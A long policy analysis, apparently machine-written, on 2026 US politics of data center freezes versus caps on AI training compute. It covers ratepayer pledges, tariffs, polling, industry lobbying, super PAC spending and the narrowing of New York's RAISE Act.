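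Households across the region share that cost, so a data center can raise bills even if it pays for every wire that serves it. Stockton University's *Most N.J. Voters Would Support Local Data Center Bans* points out that data centers in other PJM states can make electricity more expensive in New Jersey. A special tariff in one state doesn't solve this problem. New power plants could, but they take years to build.

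In Virginia, which has more data centers than any other state, the legislature's auditors found in 2024 that data centers were paying their share under existing rates. The auditors still expected the growth in demand to add $14 to $37 a month to a typical household's bill by 2040, before inflation.

Politicians often cite the total increase in bills, which reflects every cause, from storm repairs to fuel, and not just data centers. For example, Castor (2026), in *Ratepayer Protection Act Remarks*, told a House committee that bills had risen by more than 18% in a year and a half. A ratepayer could therefore be fully protected from data center costs and still see the bill go up, with no easy way to tell that the protection had worked.

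### The pledge, the bill and the tariffs

On March 4, 2026, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI signed the Ratepayer Protection Pledge at the White House. They promised to build, buy or fund enough new power generation to cover their data centers' demand, and to pay for the grid upgrades, without passing the costs to other customers (Power Magazine's *Hyperscalers Sign White House Pledge to Fund Data Center Power, Grid Upgrades*). The White House's *Ratepayer Protection Pledge Proclamation* (2026) calls these commitments national policy, but the pledge isn't a regulation.

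The White House expanded the pledge on July 23. Twenty-three governors, more than 150 electricity sellers and 29 data center developers had signed by then, according to MeriTalk. Most Republican governors were joining, while Democratic governors said the White House hadn't contacted them (Guillén (2026), in *Trump expands data center power price pledge*). Energy experts doubted that the pledge would help households much. A utility's signature has limited effect because state regulators decide how the utility divides its costs among customers.

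The Ratepayer Protection Act (H.R. 9340) would put parts of the pledge into law. Rep. Gabe Evans, a Colorado Republican, and Rep. Kathy Castor, a Florida Democrat, introduced it in June. The House Committee on Energy and Commerce approved it 52 to 0 in July, and the full House passed it 417 to 3 on September 16. The bill sets out a federal standard under which data centers would pay the full cost of the upgrades they require. States would have to start considering the standard within one year and finish within two, but they could then reject it.

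That weakness stopped the bill in the Senate. On September 30 it won 57 votes, three short of the 60 it needed to advance, according to Roll Call's *Voluntary ratepayer protection bill blocked in Senate again* (2026). Four Democrats voted to take it up. Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader, called it "toothless" and said data centers should cover their costs "by law, not by suggestion or hope or whim". The Senate does not appear to have passed it since, and it will expire when the current Congress ends in January 2027.

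Even if the bill became law, it might not change much. Analysts at ClearView Energy Partners said it would "largely reinforce" what states were already doing (Howland, 2026, *House passes ratepayer protection bill to limit data center cost shifts*). More and more states have large-load tariffs, which are separate rates and contract terms for very large customers. They typically require a long contract, a deposit and a minimum payment, so that other customers don't have to pay for equipment if a data center closes or uses less power than planned.

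Ohio approved one of the best-known tariffs in July 2025. New data centers above 25 megawatts in the territory of the utility AEP Ohio must pay for at least 85% of the electricity they say they need, whether they use it or not, for up to 12 years. Connection requests then fell from about 30,000 megawatts to 13,000. Many of the withdrawn requests were probably speculative, since developers often apply in several places for a single project. The remaining 13,000 megawatts would still be a very large addition, so the tariff protected ratepayers without preventing a large increase in computing.

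A tougher federal law has a better chance of passing in 2027 than a national freeze. Democrats will control both chambers, Schumer has already called for mandatory payments, and President Trump would have to explain vetoing something his own pledge endorses. Sen. Martin Heinrich, a New Mexico Democrat, has proposed a version that would require large customers to finance the grid equipment they need and give them reliable transmission service in return, according to Roll Call's *Bill aimed at voter anger over data centers passes House* (2026). This would protect households and might also help data centers get power sooner.

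### Do these offers win people over?

In October, Chalfant (2026) reported poll findings in *Americans open to data centers with guardrails, poll finds* that AI companies can soften support for statewide moratoriums by committing to pay for related electricity costs and to reduce local environmental impacts. The effect could be large. In the July poll for Americans for Responsible Innovation, only 24% would have stopped a data center that met similar conditions.

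Opinion outside such questions has moved the other way. The 12-point rise in local opposition that the Annenberg Public Policy Center measured came in the months after the pledge. Americans' views of how data centers affect energy costs and the environment also became more negative between January and September (Kennedy's *Americans’ views of data centers have turned more negative* (2026)). By August, more than 100 local governments had adopted bans or restrictions (McGuireWoods' *State and Federal Legislative Wave Reshaping Data Center Industry* (2026)).

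Payments may still persuade people. Many voters may never have heard of the pledge, and those who had could reasonably wait to see whether companies kept it. Bills were also still rising for other reasons. In the July poll, 80% wanted communities to know the terms of data center deals, including electricity arrangements and tax breaks, which suggests that they give little weight to promises they can't check.

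Another possibility is that bills matter less than people think. Mike Greenfield, whose firm Embold Research conducts Heatmap's polls, said the growing opposition was "mostly about energy costs" (Pluribus News' *Data centers plunge in popularity as energy costs rise*), but a Harvard survey suggests otherwise. For that survey, YouGov asked 1,000 Americans in November 2025 how a large facility in their area would affect electricity prices, pollution, jobs, growth and quality of life, and whether they would support it.

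People who expected a data center to lower electricity prices were 36 percentage points more likely to support one than people who expected it to raise them. The gap shrank by about half when Stephen Ansolabehere, the political scientist who designed the survey, accounted for their other beliefs. Expected quality of life mattered nearly three times as much as any other factor, according to the Salata Institute's *On data centers, local vibes matter more than electricity prices* (2026).

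If the remaining 18 points are a real effect, persuading someone who expects prices to rise that they won't change might add about nine points to the chance of support. Sixty-six percent expected prices to rise, so a promise on bills that convinced all of them would increase overall support by roughly six points. That would matter in a close local vote, but not where three-quarters of voters are opposed.

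The true effect could well be larger. "Quality of life" is vague enough that people who dislike a data center for any reason may say it would make life worse, and some may have been thinking of their bills. The survey also predates most of the year's campaigning over electricity prices. Still, the survey gives some reason to doubt that companies making the same promises to a real town would face the 24% found in the July poll.

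Messages about self-sufficiency are about as popular as other arguments for data centers. The Rainey Center, a policy organization, tested a statement that new data centers bring their own power and recycle their water. It had net support of 37%, compared with 36% for an argument about property taxes and 35% for one about construction jobs. Water use is also hard to separate from electricity use, because cooling systems that evaporate less water often use more power.

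### Energy abundance in both parties

The political case for these offers is that the country can have both more data centers and affordable power if it builds enough supply. This energy-abundance position has supporters in both parties, though they disagree about who should pay and whether payment should be mandatory.

Republicans usually connect the energy grievance to competition with China. Evans told the House that the buildout was necessary to stay competitive in AI, but that growth must not come "on the back of Americans working hard to pay for electric bills". The administration plans to issue permits faster, expand the grid and add power plants. In January 2026 it intervened in PJM's market, which it called "failed", and predicted the largest development of power plants in US history. Technology companies would pay for the new supply "whether they use it or not" (White House, *President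 Donald J. Trump Advances Energy Affordability with the Ratepayer Protection Pledge*, 2026).

Castor offered a Democratic version in the House committee: "The data center should pay for the power and upgrades that it needs." Third Way went further in an April memo, urging Democrats to embrace data center growth while addressing its energy demand. It called a construction moratorium "understandable" but "misguided" (Acharya and Portuondo, 2026, *Centrist group*).

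Many Democrats don't accept this. Ezra Klein and Derek Thompson's 2025 book *Abundance* made the word popular in the party, but *Is 'abundance' really dead?* (Weigel, 2026) reports that by October 2026 the movement had met strong resistance from progressives. Earlier, when the Ratepayer Protection Act was in committee, the panel's top Democrat unexpectedly called for a national moratorium, PYMNTS reported. Only three House members later voted against the bill, so most supporters of a freeze evidently saw no contradiction in also accepting protection for ratepayers.

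Some freezes are designed to end once there is enough power. The New Jersey moratorium in the poll that Friedman reported, for example, would have lasted only until the state built more power plants. Anyone who supported it only because of concerns about power supply should want construction to resume once the plants were running. The national Moratorium Act's freeze would be harder to end this way, because stable energy bills are only one of its conditions.

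### The trouble with on-site gas

Generating its own electricity is often the quickest way for a data center to avoid burdening the grid. Lawyers at Perkins Coie (2026) told companies that had signed the pledge to speed up their plans for self-generation. This often means gas turbines, which companies can install faster than a nuclear plant and, unlike solar panels, can run at night. These stand beside the data center, so neighbors who no longer have to worry about paying for its power may be exposed to the turbines' noise and exhaust.

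In Memphis in 2024 and 2025, xAI used dozens of portable gas turbines so that it could start training at its Colossus data center before the utility could supply enough power. The turbines at first ran without air permits, which the company said temporary turbines didn't need. Residents of nearby Black neighborhoods, who already lived with heavy industrial pollution, objected. The county health department issued a permit for 15 turbines in July 2025, but the dispute continued. The November vote in Ashville, Ohio, suggests that a gas plant can also be part of what people vote against.

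Support for data centers depends heavily on their power source. In a February poll by Blue Rose Research, voters supported data centers running on clean energy by 25 points and opposed those running on fossil fuels by 16 (Climate Power's *Research on AI Data Centers, Costs, and Pollution* (2026)). Climate Power campaigns for clean energy, so it had an interest in this result. Its later *Data Center Survey Memo* (2026) reports that rural voters in counties with a disputed data center were less supportive than voters overall even when the power was clean, although a majority still supported such a project.

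On-site gas generation doesn't fully protect ratepayers either. The data center still competes with power stations and homes for gas, and with utilities for turbines. If enough data centers do this, gas and new power plants become more expensive for everyone, though hardly any customers could trace the increase to data centers.

Distrust makes each of these problems harder to solve. A company can reduce noise or pay for a cleaner plant, but residents have to believe that it will keep doing so after it gets the permit. The National Security Institute's experiment also suggests that many opponents' real objection is to the AI industry, and quieter turbines would give them no reason to drop it.

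### The fate of state nuclear moratoriums

Moratoriums on new nuclear plants show how a construction freeze can fare as energy politics change over several decades. California passed the best-known one in 1976. It bars new plants until the federal government approves a proven way to permanently dispose of high-level radioactive waste. Several other states adopted similar laws.

| State | Adopted | Condition for building | Status |
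|---|---|---|---|
| California | 1976 | Permanent waste disposal | Apparently still in force |
| Montana | 1978 | Approval by the state's voters | Repealed in 2021 |
| Wisconsin | 1983 | Waste disposal, and an economic advantage for ratepayers | Repealed in 2016 |
| Kentucky | 1984 | Permanent waste disposal | Lifted in 2017 |
| Illinois | 1987 | Permanent waste disposal | Lifted for small reactors by a 2023 law and for large ones by a law signed in January 2026 |
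| West Virginia | 1996 | Waste disposal, and economic feasibility for ratepayers | Repealed in 2022 |

These laws lasted 26 years in West Virginia, 33 in Wisconsin and Kentucky, and 43 in Montana, through many changes of governor and legislature. The waste condition was a major reason. The country still has no permanent disposal site for spent fuel from power plants, and a utility couldn't meet the condition by spending money.

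But lawmakers ended five of the six moratoriums while the waste problem remained unsolved. They wanted to replace coal plants that were closing, or to get power without carbon emissions, and advocates of small reactors promised lower costs. In Illinois, expected demand from data centers added to the pressure. A moratorium can therefore end even if the original objection still stands, because legislators may decide that the need for power is more important.

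In 2022, California's legislature voted to keep Diablo Canyon, the state's last operating nuclear plant, open beyond its planned 2025 closure because it feared power shortages, but it left the ban on new plants in place. A construction freeze on data centers could similarly survive while existing sites became more important and received more power and newer chips.

The comparison probably makes data center freezes look more durable than they are. For most of this period American utilities weren't trying to build reactors, which had become extremely expensive, so the moratoriums had little effect on them. AI companies, however, want to build immediately. Repealing the nuclear moratoriums also hasn't yet produced a working new reactor in any of the five states, whereas new data centers could be running within a year or two after a repeal.

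California's law also survived a court challenge because of its economic rationale. In 1983 the US Supreme Court accepted that the state was worried about the cost of nuclear plants with nowhere to send their waste, rather than about radiation safety, which only the federal government may regulate. No comparable federal law covers AI safety today. If Congress passed one, states might have to defend their freezes on grounds such as energy bills and water use, which are complaints that companies can pay to resolve.

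### A compute cap when power is cheap

Cheap electricity doesn't address the main arguments for a compute cap. Someone who fears losing control of a very capable AI has the same reason to oppose a training run of 10^27 FLOP whether it raises a neighbor's bill by $20 or lowers it by $5. A cap would also leave companies free to build power plants and data centers, so a politician who favors abundant energy could in principle support it.

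Many advocates of new power supply want the electricity for AI. The White House presents new supply as a way to win a technological race, and a cap on training compute would defeat part of that purpose. More power would also lead to more chips, so developers would have to leave more computing capacity unused to obey a fixed cap, and more sites would have the capacity to break it.

A cap on training compute has no equivalent of the ratepayers angry about their monthly electricity bills, or of the state consumer advocates who argue about costs in rate cases. If electricity became so cheap that people stopped objecting to data centers, a cap would lose little direct support, but it would have to rely on people worried about AI itself. Most of them have never been asked about a limit on computing power.

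Companies could also offer safety tests and other guardrails to supporters of an AI pause. Judging by the forced-choice polls, this could win over most of them, just as consumer protections could win over most supporters of a freeze on data center construction.

Regulators can audit whether a data center paid for its substation, even if households can't see it on their bills, but there is no agreed test yet for showing that an AI more capable than today's is safe. A cap that stayed in place until researchers had such a test would resemble California's nuclear waste condition, which has gone unmet for 50 years. Legislators could still decide to stop waiting, as they did in Illinois.

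## Which instrument can industry lobbying undo more easily?

Developers can often defeat or get around a single local freeze, but the industry would have to win in hundreds of towns and a growing number of states to end freezes altogether. A compute cap would more likely be one national rule, which lobbyists could weaken by getting a definition or a number changed. No cap exists yet, so the evidence for this comes from laws that use compute thresholds.

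### Who lobbies against freezes

More than 200 companies, trade associations and advocacy groups lobbied in Washington on data centers between April and June 2026, up from fewer than 100 a year earlier (Cama, *Data center boom sparks lobbying surge*, 2026). The issues included electricity rates, grid connections and the proposed national moratorium. Electric utilities were among the most active. Pacific Gas and Electric spent $3.5 million on lobbying that quarter, and Southern Company spent $3.2 million. Companies don't report their spending by issue, so the filings don't show how much went toward stopping freezes.

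Cama credits the lobbying with at least keeping a national moratorium "at bay". It probably deserves only part of the credit, because many members of Congress opposed the idea anyway. Rep. Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, argued that a blanket moratorium would hand AI to China (Long and Webb, 2026, *‘I wouldn't call it panic’*). State legislatures have been more open to the idea. Two moratorium bills had reached a governor by mid-July, in Maine and New York, but neither became law.

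The Data Center Coalition, the industry's trade group, objects to rules aimed only at data centers and says its members already cover their own power costs (Broadband Breakfast's *Data Center Coalition's Josh Levi Manages a New Political Reality* (2026)). By that reasoning, it could accept a tariff on all large electricity customers but not a freeze, which applies only to data centers.

A newer group, the American Infrastructure Alliance, has funding from OpenAI, Blackstone, SoftBank and the data center operator QTS, and five building trades unions have joined it, as Nichols reported in *AI giants, unions join forces for data center fight* (2026). It plans campaigns in Texas, Georgia, Ohio, Iowa, Pennsylvania, Indiana and South Carolina, where it hopes to prevent moratoriums by helping officials write standards instead. The unions intend to mobilize their members, who can speak at county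 hearings as local residents, a kind of support OpenAI could not easily buy.

But labor as a whole is divided. The president of Long Island's building trades council argued against New York's pause (Aracich, 2026, *Debate data centers on facts, not moratoriums*). In Nevada, some unions want a moratorium while others want more projects, according to The Nevada Independent's *Some Nevada unions love data centers* (2026). Jacobin's *The Fight Over Data Centers Is Dividing the Labor Movement* (2026) describes blue-collar and white-collar workers as increasingly on opposite sides. Electricians and pipefitters would have much less reason to object to a compute cap, since construction would stay legal, but companies might build fewer data centers if the cap lasted for years.

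Local governments that want the tax revenue are harder to count than lobbyists but may matter more. Virginia's legislative auditors found in 2024 that data centers supplied up to 31% of local revenue in the counties with the most developed markets. A county that pays its teachers with that money has its own reasons to oppose a statewide freeze, as the town of Jay did in Maine.

### Suing, waiting and moving next door

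In September 2025, the board of Saline Township, Michigan, which has about 2,300 residents, voted 4 to 1 against rezoning farmland for a large data center. The developer, Related Digital, and the landowners sued within days, arguing that the township was illegally excluding a legitimate land use. The township settled in October. The developer promised about $14 million for fire departments, farmland preservation and other local purposes, and the project for OpenAI and Oracle went ahead.

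The site is planned to draw about 1.4 gigawatts. That is enough power to complete a training run at Aguirre's ceiling of 10^27 FLOP in about 29 days, by the earlier arithmetic for Nvidia's H100. A few thousand people tried to reject a project of national importance, and their board gave in after about a month.

In August 2025, the city council of Tucson, Arizona, unanimously refused to annex the site of Project Blue. Annexation would have let the project use city water. The developer responded by going ahead outside the city limits with a cooling system that uses little water, and state regulators approved the project's power agreement that December.

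Several disputes in Pennsylvania show how much depends on procedure:

- **Muncy Township:** In July 2026 the developer declared its project approved because the township had not acted in time (Williamsport Sun-Gazette's *Muncy Township Solicitor working on legal challenge to data center tactic* (2026)). State law allows such "deemed approvals". The township's lawyer believes the developer skipped a step while rushing to file before a moratorium took effect, according to Williamsport Sun-Gazette's *Muncy Township solicitor believes data center developer skipped step in process* (2026). A judge has since let two landowners continue their appeal (Williamsport Sun-Gazette's *Judge says appeal of Muncy Township data center’s ‘deemed approval’ can move* (2026)).
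- **Granville Township:** The township's lawyer rejected an application, which left the project at a standstill in early August (The Sentinel's *Data center developments at standstill* (2026)). Later that month the developers went to court against the township's new data center ordinance, as The Sentinel's *Developers issue challenge to data center ordinance* (2026) reports.
- **Upper Merion Township:** The developer Brian O'Neill sued the township, its supervisors and its planning commission to get more time for the review of his applications (6abc's *Developer sues Upper Merion Twp. as court halts action* (2026)). A court stopped the township from acting on them, but a judge lifted that order before the supervisors met to vote (6abc's *Judge lifts injunction ahead of Upper Merion Board of Supervisors vote* (2026)).

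A freeze is difficult to enact in Pennsylvania. The state's courts generally require each municipality to allow every lawful land use somewhere, and in 2001 the state supreme court ruled that townships had no power to impose a moratorium on development. But residents can use the courts too, as in the Muncy case, and a year of litigation delays construction whoever wins.

The United States has almost 39,000 counties, cities, towns and townships, so local freezes are hard and expensive for the industry to lobby away. They are fairly easy to avoid, though, because a developer needs only one place with a willing board and enough land and power. Opponents would have to win everywhere to stop construction. A statewide freeze leaves developers fewer alternatives, which is presumably why New York's worried the industry so much. Joseph Hoefer, a lobbyist, told Long and Webb that the real concern was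 the precedent.

### What AI companies spent on the midterms

AI developers and their investors are the main opponents of limits on training. Much of their election money goes through super PACs, which may raise and spend unlimited sums as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats in the 2026 elections, according to Stan (2026), *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*.

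The largest network, Leading the Future, started in August 2025 with about $100 million. It favors light regulation and national rules that would override state laws. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, are also among the biggest donors. A rival network, Public First, wants stronger safeguards and has substantial support from Anthropic, which gave millions to an associated nonprofit on the condition that none of it be spent on elections. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave the network $1 million (Sledge, 2026, *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*).

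The table lists some of the larger races, with amounts from Stan and from White’s *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (2026).

| Race | What the AI committee spent | Outcome for that committee |
|---|---|---|
| New York 12th District, Democratic primary | Leading the Future: $8.1 million against Alex Bores | Won |
| New York 12th District, Democratic primary | Public First: about $15 million for Bores | Lost |
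| South Carolina Senate | Leading the Future: $4.1–4.8 million for Darline Graham (R) | Lost |
| Michigan Senate | Alliance for a Better Future: $1 million for Mike Rogers (R) | Lost |
| Maine Senate | Alliance for a Better Future: $810,000 for Susan Collins (R) | Lost |
| Alabama 2nd District | Public First: $960,000 for Rhett Marques (R) in the primary | Lost in November |
| Colorado 8th District | Public First: $600,000 against Gabe Evans (R) | Won |
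| North Carolina 1st District | Guardrails Alliance, a pro-regulation group: $612,000 against Laurie Buckhout (R) | Won |

A Democrat won every general election in the table, so each committee's result depended on which party it had backed. These races reveal very little about whether voters punished AI money. (Evans, who lost in Colorado, had introduced the Ratepayer Protection Act.)

Reports that crypto and AI companies together spent $250 million can also mislead. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) attributes about $170 million of that to the crypto industry, including the $64 million spent to keep Sherrod Brown out of the Senate. Win rates can mislead too, because the crypto committees gave small sums to many candidates who were certain to win and could then advertise a success rate of about 92%.

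The New York primary mattered most for compute rules because Bores co-authored the RAISE Act. Opponents of the law could present his defeat as a warning to other legislators, and *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) describes punishing legislators like him as one of the committees' aims. But Bores's supporters outspent Leading the Future by nearly two to one, and the winner, Micah Lasher, also campaigned on AI safety. Leading the Future's spending may have kept Bores out of Congress without electing an opponent of the law.

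After the primaries, the AI committees withdrew from close races. Sledge calculated from federal filings that only 5% of their direct spending by late October had gone to contested general elections. Rick Claypool of Public Citizen, which campaigns against corporate money in politics, told him that the companies had underestimated the public's dislike of data centers and AI. The committees' ads often avoided the subject. Koltai's *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (2026) reviewed more than 300 online campaigns, including one ad that praised a Utah Democrat for fighting "MAGA" and another that called a Texas Republican a "MAGA warrior".

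Leading the Future also sent more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations. A watchdog group alleges this breaks disclosure rules, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), a summary of Sledge's analysis. So the industry spent heavily but tried not to make AI the issue.

### How the RAISE Act became narrower

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, but Gov. Kathy Hochul did not sign it until December, after legislators had agreed to amend it. They passed the amendments in early 2026. Technology companies and trade groups had lobbied for changes throughout.

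| | As passed in June 2025 | After the amendments |
|---|---|---|
| Training runs covered | Above 10^26 FLOP | Above 10^26 FLOP |
| Developers with the main duties | Those that had spent over $100 million on training compute | Those with annual revenue over $500 million |
| Releasing a model that creates an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Forbidden | No such ban |
| Maximum fine, first violation | $10 million | $1 million |
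| Maximum fine, later violations | $30 million | $3 million |

The FLOP threshold stayed the same, but the act lost its one outright prohibition and its fines fell by 90%. A news report that mentioned only the threshold would have missed these changes. Lobbying wasn't the only cause. Hochul wanted the law to match California's SB 53, and President Trump had signed his order against state AI laws a week before she signed the act. The act kept its 72-hour deadline for reporting safety incidents, though California gives companies 15 days.

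Amendments to California's earlier bill, SB 1047, narrowed its definition of a covered model. Early drafts covered models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP and models that performed about as well. Later versions dropped the performance test and covered only runs that both exceeded 10^26 FLOP and cost more than $100 million. At $2 an hour for an H100, a run of 10^26 FLOP costs about $139 million. At $1.40 an hour it costs about $97 million, so the bill would no longer have covered the same run if rental prices had fallen that far.

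A compute cap would give lobbyists many such openings. If the rule counted each stage of training separately, a developer under a cap of 10^26 FLOP could train one model in three stages of 9 × 10^25, for a total of 2.7 × 10^26. The rule would also have to specify how to count work on a model that another company had trained. European Commission guidelines from 2025 generally make a company responsible for a model it modifies only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. If lobbyists got a fraction like that raised to a half, few people outside the industry would notice.

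State officials can narrow construction freezes in the same way, as Hochul did when she raised the size limit in New York's freeze from 20 to 50 megawatts. But the order still forbids the very large projects its supporters most wanted to stop, while the amended RAISE Act does not forbid any training run or release on grounds of risk.

### When AI companies asked for a slowdown

On September 12, 2026, Amodei published an essay arguing that the AI industry should slow down. He wrote that an extra year or two before models reach critical abilities could greatly reduce the danger if researchers used the time well. Elon Musk called him "right", and OpenAI's Sam Altman also spoke in favor of slowing down, according to TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier*. The calls followed the resignation of Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon, who warned that the current pace could soon kill everyone.

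This makes part of the industry a possible ally of limits on training, but a slowdown is not necessarily a compute cap. Anthropic immediately committed to giving outside evaluators permanent, employee-level access to its systems. Evaluators with that access could help enforce a cap, since they might see what a company was training, but their access alone would not limit the size of a training run.

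Self-interest could explain the calls just as well as concern could. A cap set just above today's largest models would protect the companies that already have them from rivals who might train something better. However, those companies have ordered huge numbers of chips, and a cap would prevent them from using all of them for one larger training run. A company that wanted only to protect its lead might prefer expensive licensing rules, which burden small rivals more.

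The companies' spending is better evidence than their statements. OpenAI appeared among the backers of the American Infrastructure Alliance about two weeks after Altman's remarks. OpenAI could consistently favor both slower training and continued construction, because existing models need chips too. Brockman's donations to Leading the Future support light regulation, which is harder to reconcile with a slowdown. Anthropic has funded the side that wants stricter rules, so it looks like the more likely ally, though Public First has campaigned for safeguards, not a cap.

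Competition law also limits what the companies can do by themselves. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids competitors to agree to restrict output, and a private agreement to train smaller models might look like that. But since 1961 the Supreme Court has held that competitors may jointly ask the government for a law, even one that would reduce competition among them. Lobbying for a statute is therefore safer than a private pact for companies that sincerely want a limit. Competition law won't be a good excuse for companies that keep calling for a slowdown but never support a specific bill.

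President Trump rejected the calls because he wants to keep the American lead over China. The Chinese government didn't welcome them either. After Amodei wrote that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger, a foreign ministry spokesperson dismissed such talk as fearmongering. John Strand, who owns a security firm, told TechRadar that a slowdown works only if each side believes the other will slow down too. The same objection applies to an American construction freeze, but Saline Township didn't have to consider China when it voted, whereas opponents of a national cap would raise the objection at every hearing.

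Some opponents, such as Chris Koopman and Kevin Frazier of the Abundance Institute, see no difference between the two instruments. They argue that "pausing data centers is pausing AI" (Koopman and Frazier, *The problem with pausing data centers*), and that in the three years after the 2023 letter, nobody proposed a workable system of rules that a pause would buy time for. MIRI's draft agreement and Aguirre's ceilings are such proposals, though they may not work. The op-ed suggests that a cap would face many of the freeze's ideological opponents, even if the construction unions stayed out.

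### Has public attention weakened the industry?

Culpepper's theory predicts that business loses influence when the public cares about an issue. Politicians' behavior on data centers fits that well. Gov. Greg Abbott of Texas, once a promoter of data centers, said that the companies had "dug their own grave", according to Nichols. Gov. Josh Shapiro of Pennsylvania celebrated a $20 billion Amazon investment in 2025 and tightened the rules a year later. The industry now offers standards to avoid moratoriums, which it had little need to do when few people paid attention to data centers.

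Public attention helped less once a dispute reached court. Saline's residents had public opinion and a favorable board vote on their side, but a lawsuit made the outcome depend on zoning law and legal costs. Imperial County's freeze failed in the same way. Judges aren't supposed to consider how many people attended a hearing, so developers have good reason to sue wherever they expect to lose a vote.

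The RAISE Act also fits the theory, since the important changes came in negotiations that few voters followed. But it is a poor test of visibility alone, because it regulated a different industry activity and faced a threat from Washington that New York's freeze did not. Two decisions within AI policy make a better comparison. In July 2025, after a public fight, the Senate almost unanimously rejected the ban on enforcing state AI laws. Five months later, New York's legislators agreed to give up the RAISE Act's strongest provision. Both cases involved technical laws that most people had never read, so what a law regulates doesn't by itself determine how much influence the industry has. Campaigners in the Senate fight had a simple message, that Congress was about to forbid states to protect people from AI, but nobody found an equally simple way to describe the amendments in Albany.

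## Can opposition to data centers become support for limits on training?

Some opposition to data centers could probably become support for limits on training, because many opponents also distrust AI. But nobody seems to have measured how many of them would support such a limit. People who want AI slowed disagree about whether to make use of this opposition. Some see it as their best chance so far to slow AI, while others think a construction freeze would delay AI only briefly and could make a limit on training harder to pass later.

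### How much time would a freeze buy?

When Sanders said in March 2026 that he would propose a national freeze, some of those who objected share his fear of advanced AI. They argued that existing data centers would keep running and that companies would spend their money on research, or on power supplies for when construction resumed. Even a year-long freeze might delay the most advanced models by only a few months.

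A rough calculation supports this. In *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?*, Leahy and Alfour cite an estimate that GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, may have cost about $43,000 to develop, while an equivalent model now costs about $73 to train. (Both work with ControlAI, a group that wants a worldwide ban on superintelligence but opposes a US ban on new data centers.) The cost has therefore fallen by a factor of about 2.5 a year, partly because chips have become cheaper. The compute used to train the top models has grown about 4.5 times a year, and multiplying the two rates gives a factor of about 11 a year.

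If a freeze held compute constant, better methods would still bring a 2.5-fold gain in a year. Without the freeze, companies would make that gain in about four and a half months, so a year of the freeze would delay them by seven or eight months. The delay would be shorter if companies moved chips from serving customers to training, and longer if a shortage of chips slowed research on better methods.

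Supporters of a freeze can reply that its main purpose is leverage. Jacobin's *Bernie and AOC Pump the Brakes on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that the Moratorium Act's freeze would end only after Congress passed AI legislation. The freeze could therefore be worth having even if it slowed AI only a little. The delay might also leave some important decisions to the next president.

A compute cap has much the same weakness, since methods would keep improving under a fixed limit. Carlsmith (2026) argues in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* that research on methods is harder to monitor than access to chips, so any computing power outside the controls becomes more useful over time.

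Companies can also improve AI systems without training a new model, for instance by writing better instructions or better software for using tools and checking answers. If a program can reliably check the results, a model that completes a task correctly half the time can retry whenever it fails, which raises its success rate to 75% with a second attempt and 87.5% with a third, assuming the attempts are independent. Some people in the AI safety movement conclude that a freeze would leave much of AI progress unaffected, but their argument is at least as strong against a cap on training. Each extra attempt needs chips, so a freeze would make these attempts more expensive, while a cap might leave more chips available for them.

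Construction could also move abroad. *The American People Really Hate Data Centers*, an essay that takes extinction risk seriously but favors building in the US, argues that blocking American sites would send chips to countries such as the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia. The Moratorium Act's export ban would counter this by withholding American chips from countries without similar laws. The ban would not stop China from using its own chips, which is why Leahy and Alfour call a domestic ban "unilateral disarmament". They prefer an international agreement that takes effect only once enough countries have joined.

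### The risk of a partisan cause

Some safety advocates worry more about a freeze's political effects than about its limited effect on AI. Much of the public opposition to data centers comes from complaints about water and electricity, some of which these advocates consider wrong. They fear that voters and legislators could come to see AI safety as part of left-wing environmentalism, and that Republicans and technology investors might then dismiss a later limit on training. Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, also warns that badly designed restraint could cause backlash or polarization without making anyone safer.

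Some campaign material fits this description. A petition for the freeze by the progressive group Demand Progress attacks "greed-driven" data centers and the billionaires behind them. But the opposition extends well beyond the left. According to Axios, both Sanders and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump, have attacked AI as a threat to working people. Matt Levendusky of the Annenberg Public Policy Center told WHYY that data centers were "almost the antithesis of a partisan issue" (*Opposition to data center construction is rising sharply, survey says*, 2026).

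The danger seems greater among politicians than among voters. Most Republicans oppose a data center near home, but hardly any of the Republicans elected to Congress in November had supported a ban or moratorium. A Republican legislator who might accept a limit on training could hesitate if the coalition behind it also wanted to stop construction.

Sanders's involvement hasn't driven away everyone in the industry. Cappelletti reported that several employees of leading AI companies endorsed his bill to ban superintelligence, including a researcher in OpenAI's safety department and a software engineer at Google DeepMind.

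The freeze has critics on the left too. *Democratic Governance of AI Is the Real Solution*, an article in the socialist magazine Jacobin, calls a moratorium a "massive strategic blunder for the Left" and argues that it would probably worsen the concentration of wealth it was meant to stop. This could happen, for example, if computing power became scarce and companies that already owned data centers could charge more for it. The article calls instead for democratic oversight of how AI develops. Turner Lee and West (2026), two researchers at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, make a related case in *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight*.

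But oversight and a freeze are compatible, and the Moratorium Act would use a freeze to obtain oversight. A town that votes on a data center also exercises a kind of democratic control, though only over a building. The stronger part of the Jacobin argument is that activists who spend two years stopping buildings may have little time left to work out who should supervise AI companies, and how.

### Krueger's case for going after the chips

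David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal and founder of Evitable, a nonprofit that educates the public about AI risks, argues in *The midterms weren't really about data centers* (2026) that opposition to data centers already extends to AI itself. He writes that voters want a pause on AI and that Congress should negotiate an international one. The article quotes Rep. Yassamin Ansari, an Arizona Democrat, who wants a pause on advanced AI at the top of the Democrats' agenda "on day one".

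The polls show widespread unease, but much less than general agreement on a pause. Krueger cites surveys in which Americans of different parties favor a pause, and one in which 70% of Democrats wanted American companies to pause until Congress acts. But in what appears to be the same CNBC poll, people who identify with the MAGA movement preferred continued development by two to one. Quinnipiac's respondents preferred slowing development to stopping it.

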